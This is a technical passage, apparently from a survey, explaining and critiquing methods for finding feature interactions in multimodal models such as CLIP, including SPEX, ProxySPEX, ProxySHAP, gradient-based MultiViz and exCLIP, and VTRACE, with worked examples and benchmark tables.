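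Suppose the score is 1 whenever a certain patch is visible and 0 otherwise, whatever the text, so the patch doesn't interact with any word. If a model contains only a constant and the interaction between that patch and one word, and all four combinations of the two being present or absent are equally likely, the best fit has a constant of 1/3 and an interaction of 2/3. Adding the single effects of the patch and the word to the model corrects the interaction to zero. For the CLIP example, a model with single effects has 6,107 numbers to fit, made up of the constant, the 226 single effects and the 5,880 cross-modal pairs.

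If each feature is masked independently and the regression includes the single effects, leaving out the within-modality pairs adds noise to the cross-modal ones but does not systematically distort them. In a dual encoder, the arithmetic from EMAP can remove this noise, because FIxLIP's scores already form a grid of masked texts and masked images. It removes everything that depends on the image alone or the text alone, including interactions among many patches. The regression then has to use centered variables too, which means subtracting the average visibility of each patch and word before multiplying the two.

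An explanation limited to cross-modal pairs can show which image region a word is connected to, but it cannot show which parts of the input would preserve the model's score when the rest is missing. Baniecki and colleagues found that Moeller and colleagues' method, which estimates only cross-modal interactions, matched words to objects well but ranked masked inputs poorly. They attribute the poor ranking to the single effects and within-modality interactions that the method leaves out.

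The omitted pairs can also contain part of the explanation. In one photo, two patches show different parts of the word "town" on a sign, and the caption also contains the word. Baniecki and colleagues found that one of the patches interacted strongly with both the other patch and the word in the caption. Cross-modal pairs alone would connect the patches to the caption but would not show that the model combines the patches to read the sign. The researchers suspect a third-order interaction among the two patches and the word, which pairwise scores can suggest but cannot measure.

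## Finding larger sets when only a few interactions matter

The suspected interaction between the two patches of the sign and the word "town" involves three features, so measuring it means going beyond pairs. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, there are 4.7 billion sets of five features alone. But if the model relies on only a hundred or so sets, a search may not have to check the others. Identifying one set among all those with up to five features takes about 32 yes-or-no answers, so a few thousand answers could in principle identify a hundred sets.

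The methods in this section look for a model's large interactions without listing the rest. They only work if the interactions are sparse, meaning that few of them are large. Two of the methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, search for large Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient is added to the score when an even number of its features are visible and subtracted when the number is odd.

### SPEX: sorting interactions into bins

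Kang and colleagues design SPEX's masks so that simple sums of the scores divide the Fourier coefficients among a few hundred bins. Each bin's value is the total of its coefficients. If only one of them is large, the bin's value is roughly that coefficient, and the remaining step is to find which features it belongs to.

In an invented example, an input has five patches, P1 to P5, and three words, W1 to W3, which gives 256 possible kept sets. Only two Fourier coefficients are nonzero, 0.3 for {P2, W1} and 0.2 for {P1, P4, W2}. The first model call masks everything, and the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The second call leaves P1, P3, P5 and W3 visible. Because P1 is the only visible member of the larger set, that set's 0.2 is subtracted, and the score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The average of the two scores is 0.3 and half their difference is 0.2, so two calls are enough to put the coefficients into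 separate bins.

To find the members of each set, switch one feature in both calls, from masked to visible or the reverse, and recalculate the bins.

| | No switch | P1 switched | P2 switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Second call | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bin 1 (average) | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Bin 2 (half the difference) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Switching P1 reverses the sign of bin 2 only, so P1 belongs to the set with the coefficient 0.2. Switching P2 reverses bin 1 only, so P2 belongs to the other set. Repeating this for all eight features identifies both sets in 18 calls in total, without enumerating pairs or triples.

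SPEX switches features in groups, because switching 226 features one at a time would be wasteful. It takes the groups from an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair garbled messages, and 45 groups are enough for 226 features. The pattern of sign changes in a bin then reveals the members of the interaction, provided that members and misread signs total at most five. SPEX can therefore decode an interaction of order three even if noise has reversed two of the 45 signs, but it can decode one of order five only if every sign is correct. A refinement that gives clear signs more weight than doubtful ones can sometimes do better.

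Two large coefficients may also land in the same bin. SPEX therefore sorts the coefficients in three different ways, each with 256 bins. When it decodes a coefficient in one sorting, it subtracts that coefficient from the other two sortings, which may leave another coefficient alone in its bin.

Kang and colleagues give the approximate number of model calls as

$$C \cdot 2^b \cdot t \cdot \log_2 n,$$

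where C is the number of sortings (3), 2^b the number of bins (256), t the limit of the code (5) and n now the total number of features. For 226 features this is about 30,000. The exact number in their table is 35,328, because each bin needs one unswitched run as well as the 45 switched ones. At ten calls per second, that takes about an hour. Fitting all the pairs by regression requires at least 25,652 scores, so SPEX can search for sets of up to five features with a similar number of calls.

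Kang and colleagues give two text examples of what larger sets can add. In the first, a model answers a question using 128 sentences from Wikipedia articles, three of which human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. The strongest third-order interaction SPEX found, out of 341,376 possible triples, was among exactly those three sentences. The second is a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered it incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a fourth-order interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model toward the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

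The example with a picture masks only the 48 cells of the photo of the dog and the basketball and leaves the question intact. The interaction between the dog and the ball is therefore within the image, and the example contains no cross-modal interactions, which makes it less relevant to multimodal explanation than it looks. Finding cross-modal interactions would require treating the words of the question as features too. This would not add any model calls, because SPEX uses 27,648 for anything from 37 to 92 features.

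### How sparse are the interactions?

Kang and colleagues report that far less than a trillionth of all possible coefficients are nonzero in SPEX's explanations of long texts. This share is not very informative, because there are so many possible coefficients that even a million nonzero ones would be a negligible fraction. It is more useful to know how well a short list of coefficients predicts the model's scores on new masked inputs. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in those scores that the explanation accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

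| Task | Features | Coefficients found | R², SPEX | R², best single-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

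SPEX beats single-feature explanations throughout, so interactions clearly matter. But the longer the reviews, the fewer coefficients it finds and the less they explain. This is probably because a growing part of the model's behavior is spread over coefficients too small for SPEX to detect, since the model is unlikely to use fewer interactions for a long review than for a short one. The table is good evidence that a short list of coefficients captures much of a model's behavior, but not that all the others are close to zero.

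With 32 to 63 features, regression on single features and pairs did almost as well as SPEX on average. It reached an R² of 0.90 on film reviews and 0.59 on the questions about several articles, compared with 0.93 and 0.57 for SPEX. These results don't show that larger sets usually matter much. The evidence for larger sets comes more from individual inputs, like the one with the three sentences.

The evidence for image and text together comes from *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which explains how CLIP matches photos from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with their captions. Each input had 60 to 85 features, made up of 48 image patches and the words of the caption. With enough model calls, SPEX reached an R² above 0.9, and about 200 coefficients were enough for a good explanation. This is encouraging, but the explained score was CLIP's training loss, which depends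 on how well other photos and captions match as well as on the similarity of the given pair. The test also measured all interactions together, so it doesn't show how many of the 200 coefficients were cross-modal.

### ProxySPEX: reading interactions from trees

ProxySPEX uses a proxy, a simple model that imitates the explained one and is easier to analyze. It runs the explained model on random masks and fits decision trees to the scores. A decision tree checks whether one feature is visible, then checks another feature in each branch, until it reaches a leaf with a predicted score. ProxySPEX builds the trees with gradient boosting, which adds hundreds or thousands of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones.

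Only features that appear on the same path through a tree can interact in the proxy. Tree depth therefore limits the number of features in an interaction. For example, trees of depth three cannot contain an interaction of four features. ProxySPEX tries depths of three, five and unlimited, and chooses the one that best predicts scores left out of the fitting. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without further model calls, and keeps the largest. Finally, it can refit these coefficients to the original scores.

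Trees suit this task if the interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction comes with large effects among its subsets. For example, the direct subsets of an interaction between a patch and two words are the three pairs. Butler and colleagues examined the largest coefficients that SPEX had found for CLIP and for film reviews. On average, over 80% of the direct subsets were also among the largest.

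This average makes the hierarchy look somewhat stronger than it is, because it includes single features, whose only direct subset is the empty set. In Butler and colleagues' illustration, the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, feature 1, feature 2 and the pair {1, 3}. The average is 7/8, although only one of the pair's two direct subsets is among the four. Another of their measures is more convincing. For nearly 100% of the large coefficients, the set can be built up one feature at a time, as a tree does when it grows, with every intermediate set also having a large coefficient.

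Some of this hierarchy comes from how the Fourier coefficient is defined. If a model responds only when all members of a set are visible, every subset has a Fourier coefficient of the same size. A large coefficient for a pair therefore doesn't show that the pair matters apart from the larger set. These equal coefficients help the search, though, because those of the smaller subsets lead the tree to the full set.

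In the CLIP test, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. The whole procedure, including the fitting, was about five times faster. Butler and colleagues set the number of calls with the rule

$$\alpha \cdot n \log_2 n,$$

with α between 2 and 8. For 226 features this gives about 3,500 calls at the lowest setting and 14,100 at the highest, or 6 to 24 minutes at ten calls per second. The rule is a rough guide borrowed from signal processing, not a guarantee. A sensible precaution is to set aside some masked inputs, check how well the trees predict them, and add calls if the predictions are poor.

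### ProxySHAP: other scores and an optional correction

ProxySPEX first extracts Fourier coefficients and then converts them into whatever interaction score the user wants. This is slow for deep trees, because a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d coefficients. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, skips the Fourier coefficients and calculates Shapley, Banzhaf and several other interaction scores directly from the tree's leaves.

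The earlier synergy example shows why this is possible. A tree that splits first on the word "white" and then on the brown dog has four leaves, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.80. To get the pair's interaction, each leaf's score is added or subtracted depending on which of the two features are masked on its path. The result is 0.55, the same second-order difference as before. In a larger tree, each leaf's weight also depends on the other features on its path. Extracting interactions this way was mostly between twice and more than 10,000 times faster than going through Fourier coefficients, but it requires just as many model calls.

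These scores are exact for the trees, but the trees only approximate the model, so ProxySHAP can add a correction. For every mask already tested, it subtracts the trees' prediction from the model's score, then estimates the interactions in these differences by weighted averaging. If the sample included every possible mask, the corrected result would be exact.

With a limited sample, the correction can add more error than it removes. A pair's Shapley interaction gives much weight to the mask that hides only those two features. Suppose the sampling makes every number of visible features equally likely, as in Thies and colleagues' analysis. With 30 features, this mask appears about once in 13,500 draws, and the correction multiplies the remainder by 465 to make up for its rarity. With 226 features, it appears once in 5.8 million draws, and the multiplier is about 25,700. A small error in the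 trees can then produce a large error in the correction.

Thies and colleagues prove that for interactions of order k ≥ 2, the variance of such an estimate grows roughly as n^(k−1) divided by the number of calls. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is far larger than n^(k−1). In their experiments, it still improved pairwise Shapley scores for up to 90 features with enough calls. For triples, it worsened the results above 30 features even with many calls.

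Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, texts, molecules and image-text pairs. It generally had the lowest error with both few and many calls, though pairwise regression sometimes had lower error on tables with about 30 features when many calls were allowed. In 24 of the 54 datasets, the explained model was itself a collection of trees, which favors a proxy made of trees. They acknowledge this and note that ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of models.

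The multimodal test used 200 MS-COCO photos with captions, two versions of CLIP and 1,000 to 100,000 calls per explanation. ProxySHAP without the correction ranked the features better than ProxySPEX and FIxLIP's regression, judging by how sharply CLIP's score changed when the most important features were added or removed. The correction made the computation about ten times slower and didn't improve the result. This fits the rule, since the inputs had about 60 to 72 features.

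Trees have an advantage over regression when calls are scarce. With 72 features, a pairwise regression has 2,629 numbers to fit, and 1,000 scores cannot determine them all. Trees don't need a separate number for each pair, so they can use mainly the features with the strongest effects. The advantage should matter most for fused models, where each call yields only one score. For the larger CLIP model, a dual encoder, reusing masked images and texts turned 1,000 calls into about 26,000 scores, which gives regression much more data.

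Although the method handles larger sets, this test measured only pairs. It shows that trees can find cross-modal pairs efficiently, but there is still little evidence that they can do the same for sets of three or more in multimodal models.

### When neither feature gives a first split

A tree chooses its splits greedily. At each step, it picks the feature that best separates high scores from low ones, without considering later splits. This fails for an exclusive-or, where the output depends on whether two features match and neither feature has any effect on average.

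Such a case arises naturally when an explanation swaps features between two meaningful states instead of masking them, as Kim and colleagues do in CUBE. Suppose a photo shows one dog, either white or brown, and the question is either "Is the dog white?" or "Is the dog brown?" A perfect model gives these scores for "yes".

| | "Is the dog white?" | "Is the dog brown?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
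| White dog | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Brown dog | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Splitting on the color of the dog leaves an average of 0.5 in both branches, and so does splitting on the word. Neither split improves the tree's predictions by itself, even though the interaction explains everything. Once the tree has split on one of these features, it can find the interaction immediately by splitting on the other, but with 226 features to choose from, it is more likely to split on noise. If the first five splits on a path are random, there is about a 4% chance that they include the dog or the word.

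Masking makes an exact exclusive-or less likely. In the synergy example, the brown dog has a clear average effect, so the tree can start there. A tree can even handle the earlier question "Is the dog not white?", because only the dog has an average effect of zero. The tree can split on "not" first, and the dog's opposite effects then appear in the two branches.

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, study models in which only a few features matter and every mask is equally likely. If the feature sets with nonzero Fourier coefficients can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature, the number of samples a greedy tree needs typically grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. If no such order exists, as in an exclusive-or, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with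 the number of features. This exponential lower bound also holds for random forests, which average many trees.

The tree also needs many samples when the first step has a weak effect. In one of their examples, the tree can reach a third-order interaction only through a single feature with a small effect α, and it needs at least on the order of 1/α² samples. Halving α quadruples this minimum.

Experiments support the theory. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025) hid an exclusive-or of two features among irrelevant ones, and random forests became significantly less accurate as the number of irrelevant features grew. Boosting doesn't solve the problem, because the errors left for the next tree still contain the same exclusive-or. Boosted trees performed poorly when Butler and colleagues tested them on an artificial function made of ten random sets of five features,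 where no subset of those sets had an effect of its own.

An exclusive-or of two features is the easiest case for SPEX, because it has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient apart from the constant. It is also the hardest case for ProxySPEX. When the model is likely to be checking whether two features match, as in questions about whether two things have the same color, SPEX is the safer choice despite the additional calls.

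A better tree search can also help. The scores collected for the trees usually contain enough information to reveal the exclusive-or, but the greedy search misses it. Tan and colleagues prove that the best-fitting tree, if one could find it, would need few samples even for an exclusive-or. *Uncovering Feature Interdependencies in High-Noise Environments with Stepwise Lookahead Decision Forests* (2020) comes closer to finding that tree by choosing each split together with the two splits below it. This takes more computation but no further model calls.

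For pairs, one can estimate all 5,880 cross-modal Fourier coefficients from the scores already collected. With 14,100 random masks, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.8% of the scores' standard deviation, so a coefficient above about 4% would stand out from chance even among this many candidates. In the dog example, the coefficient is as large as the standard deviation, so this check would almost certainly detect it. The check doesn't extend well to larger sets, because it would again have to list them all.

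Another remedy is to use unequal probabilities. *The staircase property* (2021), which studies how neural networks learn functions that build up one feature at a time, notes that trees of limited depth nearly always have this structure if each feature's probability of being in one of its two states is chosen separately at random. If the question asks about "white" 70% of the time, a white dog gets an average score of 0.7 and a brown dog 0.3, so the tree can split first on the dog's color. The effect shrinks quickly as the exclusive-or involves more features.

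### When many interactions are moderately large

SPEX depends most directly on sparsity, because it needs bins that contain only one large coefficient. If 100 coefficients of similar size fall into the bins at random, each has about a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of the three sortings. With 1,000 coefficients, the chance is 6%, and subtracting the few that SPEX can decode would not separate the rest. Doubling the number of bins helps but doubles the number of calls. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

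Trees degrade more gradually, capturing the strongest effects first and needing more scores to pick up the weaker ones. Kim and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with other methods on models of house prices, wine quality and income that had 8 to 14 features. ProxySPEX had lower errors than CUBE at several small budgets but improved more slowly with more calls, and pairwise regression was the most accurate at the largest budgets. The test used only tabular data, but it suggests using trees when calls are scarce and regression when there are enough calls to fit every pair.

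Dual encoders could produce many moderate interactions. Their score is a dot product, so the Fourier coefficient of a cross-modal set is the dot product of two vectors, one for its patches and one for its words. If 30 sets of patches and 20 sets of words each have a noticeable effect on their own encoder's output, they can combine into 600 cross-modal interactions. Butler and colleagues' 200 coefficients suggest that this wasn't a serious problem with short captions, but it could be with longer texts or finer image grids.

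Having many moderate interactions makes important sets harder to find, but it doesn't necessarily make a pair chosen in advance harder to measure. CUBE estimates pairs without assuming sparsity. It runs the model on each input and on its opposite, in which every feature is switched to its other state, to cancel single effects and third-order interactions. Kim and colleagues tested it on two artificial functions with 12 features, in which the pair being measured had a Fourier coefficient of 0.8. One function had a single other interaction with a coefficient of 1, and the other spread the same total strength over 45 pairs. The mean squared error was the same for both. With the single strong interaction, most estimates were exact, but about one in 58 had the wrong sign. With the 45 weaker ones, errors were common but never large enough to reverse the sign.

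Redundancy can spread an important effect over so many coefficients that each one looks negligible. In the earlier example, the score is high only if the word "dog" and at least one of the dog's four patches are visible. When each feature is visible half the time, at least one patch is visible in 15 of 16 cases, so the score depends almost entirely on the word. The word's own Fourier coefficient accounts for 88% of the variation. The rest comes from 30 coefficients that involve the patches, each a fifteenth as large as the word's.

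An explanation that keeps only the largest coefficient would therefore have an R² of 0.88 but leave out the dog. Lowering the cutoff would add all 30 small coefficients and make the explanation barely readable. Treating the four patches as one feature solves both problems because it leaves a single pair.

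## Using gradients and the model's internal structure instead of masking

The search methods above need only the model's scores. Someone who also has the weights can compute gradients, which show how quickly the score changes as each part of the input changes. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, calculates the gradients for every patch and word in a single backward pass. Differentiating again extends this to pairs of features.

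### The mixed second derivative

Let x be the visibility of a patch, from 0 (masked) to 1 (fully visible), and let y be the same for a word. The mixed second derivative of the score f measures how fast the patch's effect changes as the word becomes more visible. It is therefore zero everywhere in an additive model. Its average over all levels of visibility is exactly the second-order difference:

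$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y}\,dx\,dy.$$

Liang and colleagues use this derivative in MultiViz to find cross-modal interactions. The user picks a word, which the model represents as a list of numbers called an embedding. MultiViz computes the gradient of the score with respect to these numbers, adds up its entries, and differentiates the sum with respect to every pixel, which gives a heat map for that word. The second differentiation is repeated for each token, so a text with 30 tokens takes 30 of these passes to cover all 5,880 pairs in the CLIP example.

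Adding up the entries is questionable because the total measures the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same small amount, which no actual change of word does. Measuring the effect along the line from the mask token's embedding to the word's embedding would come closer to what masking measures.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. For 52 phrases that each describe one object, they checked whether that object had the strongest average derivative. With MDETR, which answers 99.5% of the questions correctly, the object ranked first for 55.8% of the phrases and in the top two for 80.7%. With an older model that answers 68.5% correctly, the figures were 21.2% and 32.7%. This suggests that the derivatives reflect real interactions. However, they differentiated the sum of all the answers' logits,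 so the method would miss an interaction that raises one answer's logit and lowers another's by the same amount.

The results were much weaker on 20 captioned photos from the Flickr30k collection. The method matched phrases to objects 44% of the time for ViLT, a fused model, and 35% for CLIP, compared with 34% for random matching.

### Zero derivatives despite an interaction

Liang and colleagues define an interaction by the average squared derivative over many inputs, but their program computes the derivative only at the input it is explaining. A zero there proves little. Suppose the score is

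$$f(x,y) = \max(0,\; x + y - 1).$$

The score max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 when both features are visible and 0 in the other three cases, so its second-order difference is 1. Near the complete input, however, the score equals x + y − 1, whose mixed derivative is zero. The whole interaction comes from the fold along the line x + y = 1, where the second derivative doesn't exist.

Many neural networks are made of straight pieces because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that methods based on second derivatives find no interactions in these networks, since the second derivative of a straight piece is zero. It replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of almost the same shape, without retraining the network. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead smooths the whole network by averaging its output over small random changes to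 the input.

Smoothing makes the derivative nonzero, but its value at a single input depends heavily on the amount of smoothing. In the example above, the mixed derivative at the complete input is 0.20 with a gentle SoftPlus curve (sharpness 1) and 0.0005 with a sharper one (sharpness 10). Averaging the sharper curve's derivative over all levels of visibility gives 0.86, close to the true value of 1, so averaging is the more important correction. It also helps when a smooth model's score has leveled off near its maximum, where all derivatives are small.

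Most current transformers use smooth functions, so exact zeros are mainly a problem for older architectures. Some models also contain steps that block gradients. LXMERT, for example, receives objects from a separate detector, so Liang and colleagues could differentiate only with respect to those objects, not the pixels.

### Splitting a dual encoder's score into pairs

In a dual encoder, the mixed derivative is the product of two first derivatives, one from each encoder. This avoids the ReLU problem and makes averaging much easier. Moeller and colleagues use it to divide the similarity of an image and a caption among all pairs of patches and words. Their code has the name exCLIP, later comparisons call the method XCLIP, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) calls it Integrated Jacobians. The derivation has four steps:

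1. Start with the second-order difference between the whole image a and the whole text b. As shown earlier, it equals [g(a) − g(r_a)] · [h(b) − h(r_b)], where g and h are the encoders and r_a and r_b are the reference inputs, a black image and a text of filler tokens.
2. Move in a straight line from the black image to the photo. At each point, the derivative of g with respect to patch i shows how the patch is changing the image vector. Average these derivatives along the line and multiply by the patch's total change. The result, G_i, is the patch's share of the change in the image vector, and the shares of all patches add up to g(a) − g(r_a).
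3. Do the same for the text, which gives a share H_j for each word.
4. Replace both brackets with these sums and multiply out:

$$[\,g(a)-g(r_a)\,]\cdot[\,h(b)-h(r_b)\,] = \sum_i \sum_j G_i \cdot H_j.$$

The term G_i · H_j is the score of patch i and word j. Moeller and colleagues approximate the averages with 50 points on each line.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries. In a photo of a dog and a ball, the dog contributes (0.6, −0.1) and the ball (−0.1, 0.5). In the caption, "dog" contributes (0.5, −0.2) and "ball" (−0.1, 0.6). Multiplying each image vector by each caption vector gives the table.

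| | "dog" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Ball | −0.15 | 0.31 |

The four scores add up to 0.36, the same as multiplying the total image change (0.5, 0.4) by the total text change (0.4, 0.4).

The table's entries add up to the similarity only if the reference inputs are uninformative, meaning that the score is close to zero when they replace the image, the text or both. If the similarity is 0.30 and the score is 0.15 in each of these three cases, the entries add up to only 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.15, half of the similarity. Checking the three cases takes three model calls.

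The method also reduces interactions among three or more features to pairs. If two patches of a sign affect the image vector only when both are visible, and their effects combine by multiplication, the method assigns half of the joint effect to each patch. The table then connects each patch to the word "town" without showing that the effect depends on both being visible.

Computing the table takes a lot of work because backpropagation differentiates one output number at a time, and the vectors of CLIP ViT-B/16 have 512 entries. With 50 points, a direct implementation needs 25,600 backward passes per encoder. Moeller and colleagues keep this manageable by running the passes in batches and starting from the second-last hidden layer of each encoder, so the passes cover only the end of the network. But starting there means that a patch's score may partly reflect its neighbors, as it may when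 encoded patches are masked.

### What the method found in CLIP

Moeller and colleagues tested whether a word's highest-scoring patch lies inside the box that human annotators drew around the object. They used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from MS-COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k. The table shows how often the patch was inside the box for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | MS-COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
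| Derivatives averaged over 50 points | 79.0% | 72.1% |
| Derivatives at the complete input only | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| Product of hidden patch and word vectors | 38.1% | 37.4% |
| Model fitted to 1,000 masked inputs | 34.9% | 33.1% |

The second method uses the same formula with a single point and zeros as the reference, so the gap between the first two rows is evidence for averaging. The last row is a poor test of masking because the fitted model has one weight for each patch-word pair, about 2,000 for 196 patches and ten words, but only 1,000 masked inputs to determine them. The model also leaves out the individual effects of patches and words, and this omission can create false interactions.

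Moeller and colleagues removed the highlighted patches in order of their scores to check whether CLIP depends on them. The area under the similarity curve fell to 16.3, compared with 20.5 when patches were removed in random order. Restoring the highest-scoring patches first raised it to 24.4.

CLIP also appears to penalize mismatches. In photos with two different objects, both mentioned in the caption, the score between a word and the object it named was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. When Moeller and colleagues replaced an object in the caption with a wrong one, the score for the original object's region fell in 95.2% of 100 hand-written MS-COCO examples and 74.1% of automatically generated ones.

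Results varied widely between objects. In a CLIP model trained on the public LAION dataset, an average of 92% of the positive score for "sheep" fell inside the box, but only 7% for "snowboard". About half of the worst failures across three models involved scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP has difficulty distinguishing such objects. This is likely, because training the LAION model further on MS-COCO captions raised its accuracy on the box test from 63.3% to 83.2% without any change to the explanation method. However, a faithful explanation can still score low for a snowboard if the model recognizes snowboarding from the snow, because the explanation should then highlight the snow.

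### A model with separate parts for each kind of evidence

One can also build a model whose structure separates the kinds of evidence. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* does this with a mixture of experts, small networks whose predictions the model combines in a weighted average. For an image and a text, one expert specializes in evidence found only in the image, one in evidence found only in the text, one in synergy and one in redundancy. An extra term in the training objective pushes them toward these roles. The weights show how much each expert contributes to a prediction, but an expert may not have learned its intended role.

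The paper scores synergistic pairs with the second-order difference. For redundancy it defines another score, since a negative difference can also mean conflict. Let g_max be the larger of the two features' individual gains and g_both their joint gain. For positive gains, the score on one kept set is

$$\frac{\min(g_{\text{both}},\, g_{\max})}{1 + |g_{\text{both}} - g_{\max}|}.$$

The paper averages the numerator and the difference separately over several kept sets. In the invented examples from the beginning, the new score separates the pairs well, giving 0.62 for the redundant pair and 0.03 for the conflicting one. But it fails when one feature does nothing. If a patch adds 0.65 and a word adds nothing, the joint gain and the score are both 0.65, which is higher than the score for the truly redundant pair. Using the smaller individual gain in the numerator would fix this.

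The paper evaluates the model on three benchmarks: movie genres from posters and plot summaries (MM-IMDb), types of app screen from screenshots and wireframes (ENRICO), and hate speech in tweets with images (MMHS150K). ENRICO combines two kinds of image and has no separate text. To test the pair scores, the paper forms all cross-modal pairs from the most important 10% of features in each modality, then masks 5% of these pairs, chosen either at random or by score. The table gives the F1 score for MM-IMDb and accuracy for the others, in percent.

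| Benchmark | No masking | Random pairs, synergy expert | Top synergy pairs | Random pairs, redundancy expert | Top redundancy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | 67.9 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 61.4 | 59.3 |
| ENRICO | 54.8 | 51.4 | 48.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| MMHS150K | 70.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.5 |

For synergy on MMHS150K, masking the top-ranked pairs does practically the same damage as masking random ones, contrary to the paper's claim that the top-ranked pairs always did more. On MM-IMDb, masking random pairs from the important features accounts for most of the loss, and ranking the pairs adds only one or two points. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the same number of pairs can involve different numbers of features. Twenty pairs might share one patch or use twenty different ones. Masking both members of a pair also removes their individual effects along with their interaction.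 The test is therefore weak evidence that the scores identify the right interactions.

The new model scores higher than the earlier I²MoE, with an F1 score of 67.9 versus 60.3 on MM-IMDb and an accuracy of 51.3% versus 45.4% on ENRICO, averaged over three training runs. The paper attributes this to using individual patches and tokens, but it is inconsistent about whether both models had the same encoders, so better encoders may explain part of the gain. The larger limitation is that this approach can't explain an existing model, so it is only an option for someone about to train one.

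### Tracing information between tokens

Large vision-language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so evidence from the image can reach the answer through many intermediate words. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows these paths with a method called VTRACE.

In a transformer, attention updates each token's representation with information from earlier tokens. For each pair of tokens, VTRACE measures how closely the direction of the earlier token's contribution matches that of the later token's total update. It first subtracts the average contribution of the earlier token's modality, so that the comparison uses only what distinguishes a patch from other patches or a word from other words. It then drops negative values and averages the rest over all layers.

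The resulting table W covers only direct steps. To include indirect ones, VTRACE multiplies the entries along each path and adds up all paths. Suppose a patch showing a police officer's cap contributes 0.05 directly to the answer, 0.5 to the word "badge" in the reasoning, and "badge" contributes 0.4 to the answer. The total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. Since information only flows forward, every path ends, and a single matrix calculation gives the sum over all of them:

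$$R = (I - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - I,$$

where Ŵ is W divided by its largest entry, I is the identity matrix and γ determines how much longer paths count. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a patch with an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd when they counted all paths.

VTRACE then combines these numbers into one score per input token. Text tends to receive higher scores than images, so VTRACE rescales the image scores using three extra runs in which the image, the text or both are masked. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues removed and restored tokens in order of their scores and compared the results with those of seven other methods. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE improved the insertion measure by 7.1% and the deletion measure by 18.0% on average. Tracing a whole response took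 0.26 seconds.

These tests show that VTRACE ranks single tokens well, but they don't test whether its pairwise table measures interaction. Information can flow between two tokens that don't interact. In an additive model, for example, a patch and a word both pass information to the answer, and the patch's information may pass through the word's position on the way. This produces a strong patch-word link even though the word's meaning doesn't change the patch's effect.

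Two features can also interact without any direct flow between them. For example, the word "white" may increase the flow of information from the dog to the answer. The table shows a strong link from the dog to the answer, but not that this link depends on "white". Detecting that dependence would require masking the word and checking how the link and the final score change.

The rescaling step also hides interactions, because it uses the Shapley value, which splits them between image and text. But its three masked runs are enough to calculate the overall image-text interaction. If masking the image lowers the log-probability of the response by 2, masking the text lowers it by 3, and masking both lowers it by 4, the interaction is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1.

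### Cost, access and order

The table compares these methods with ProxySPEX, which works by masking.

| Method | Computation for one explanation | Access needed | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiViz (Liang and colleagues) | One second-derivative pass per word | Weights of a differentiable model | Pairs |
| exCLIP (Moeller and colleagues) | 50 points per encoder, each with one partial backward pass per vector entry | Weights of a dual encoder | Pairs |
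| Mixture of experts (*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*) | 16 runs of the shared layers per pair | A specially trained model | Pairs |
| VTRACE (Yuan and colleagues) | One run with recorded attention and three masked runs | Weights and internal representations | Single features |
| ProxySPEX | About 3,500 to 14,100 masked runs for 226 features | Scores only | Sets of any size that the trees contain |

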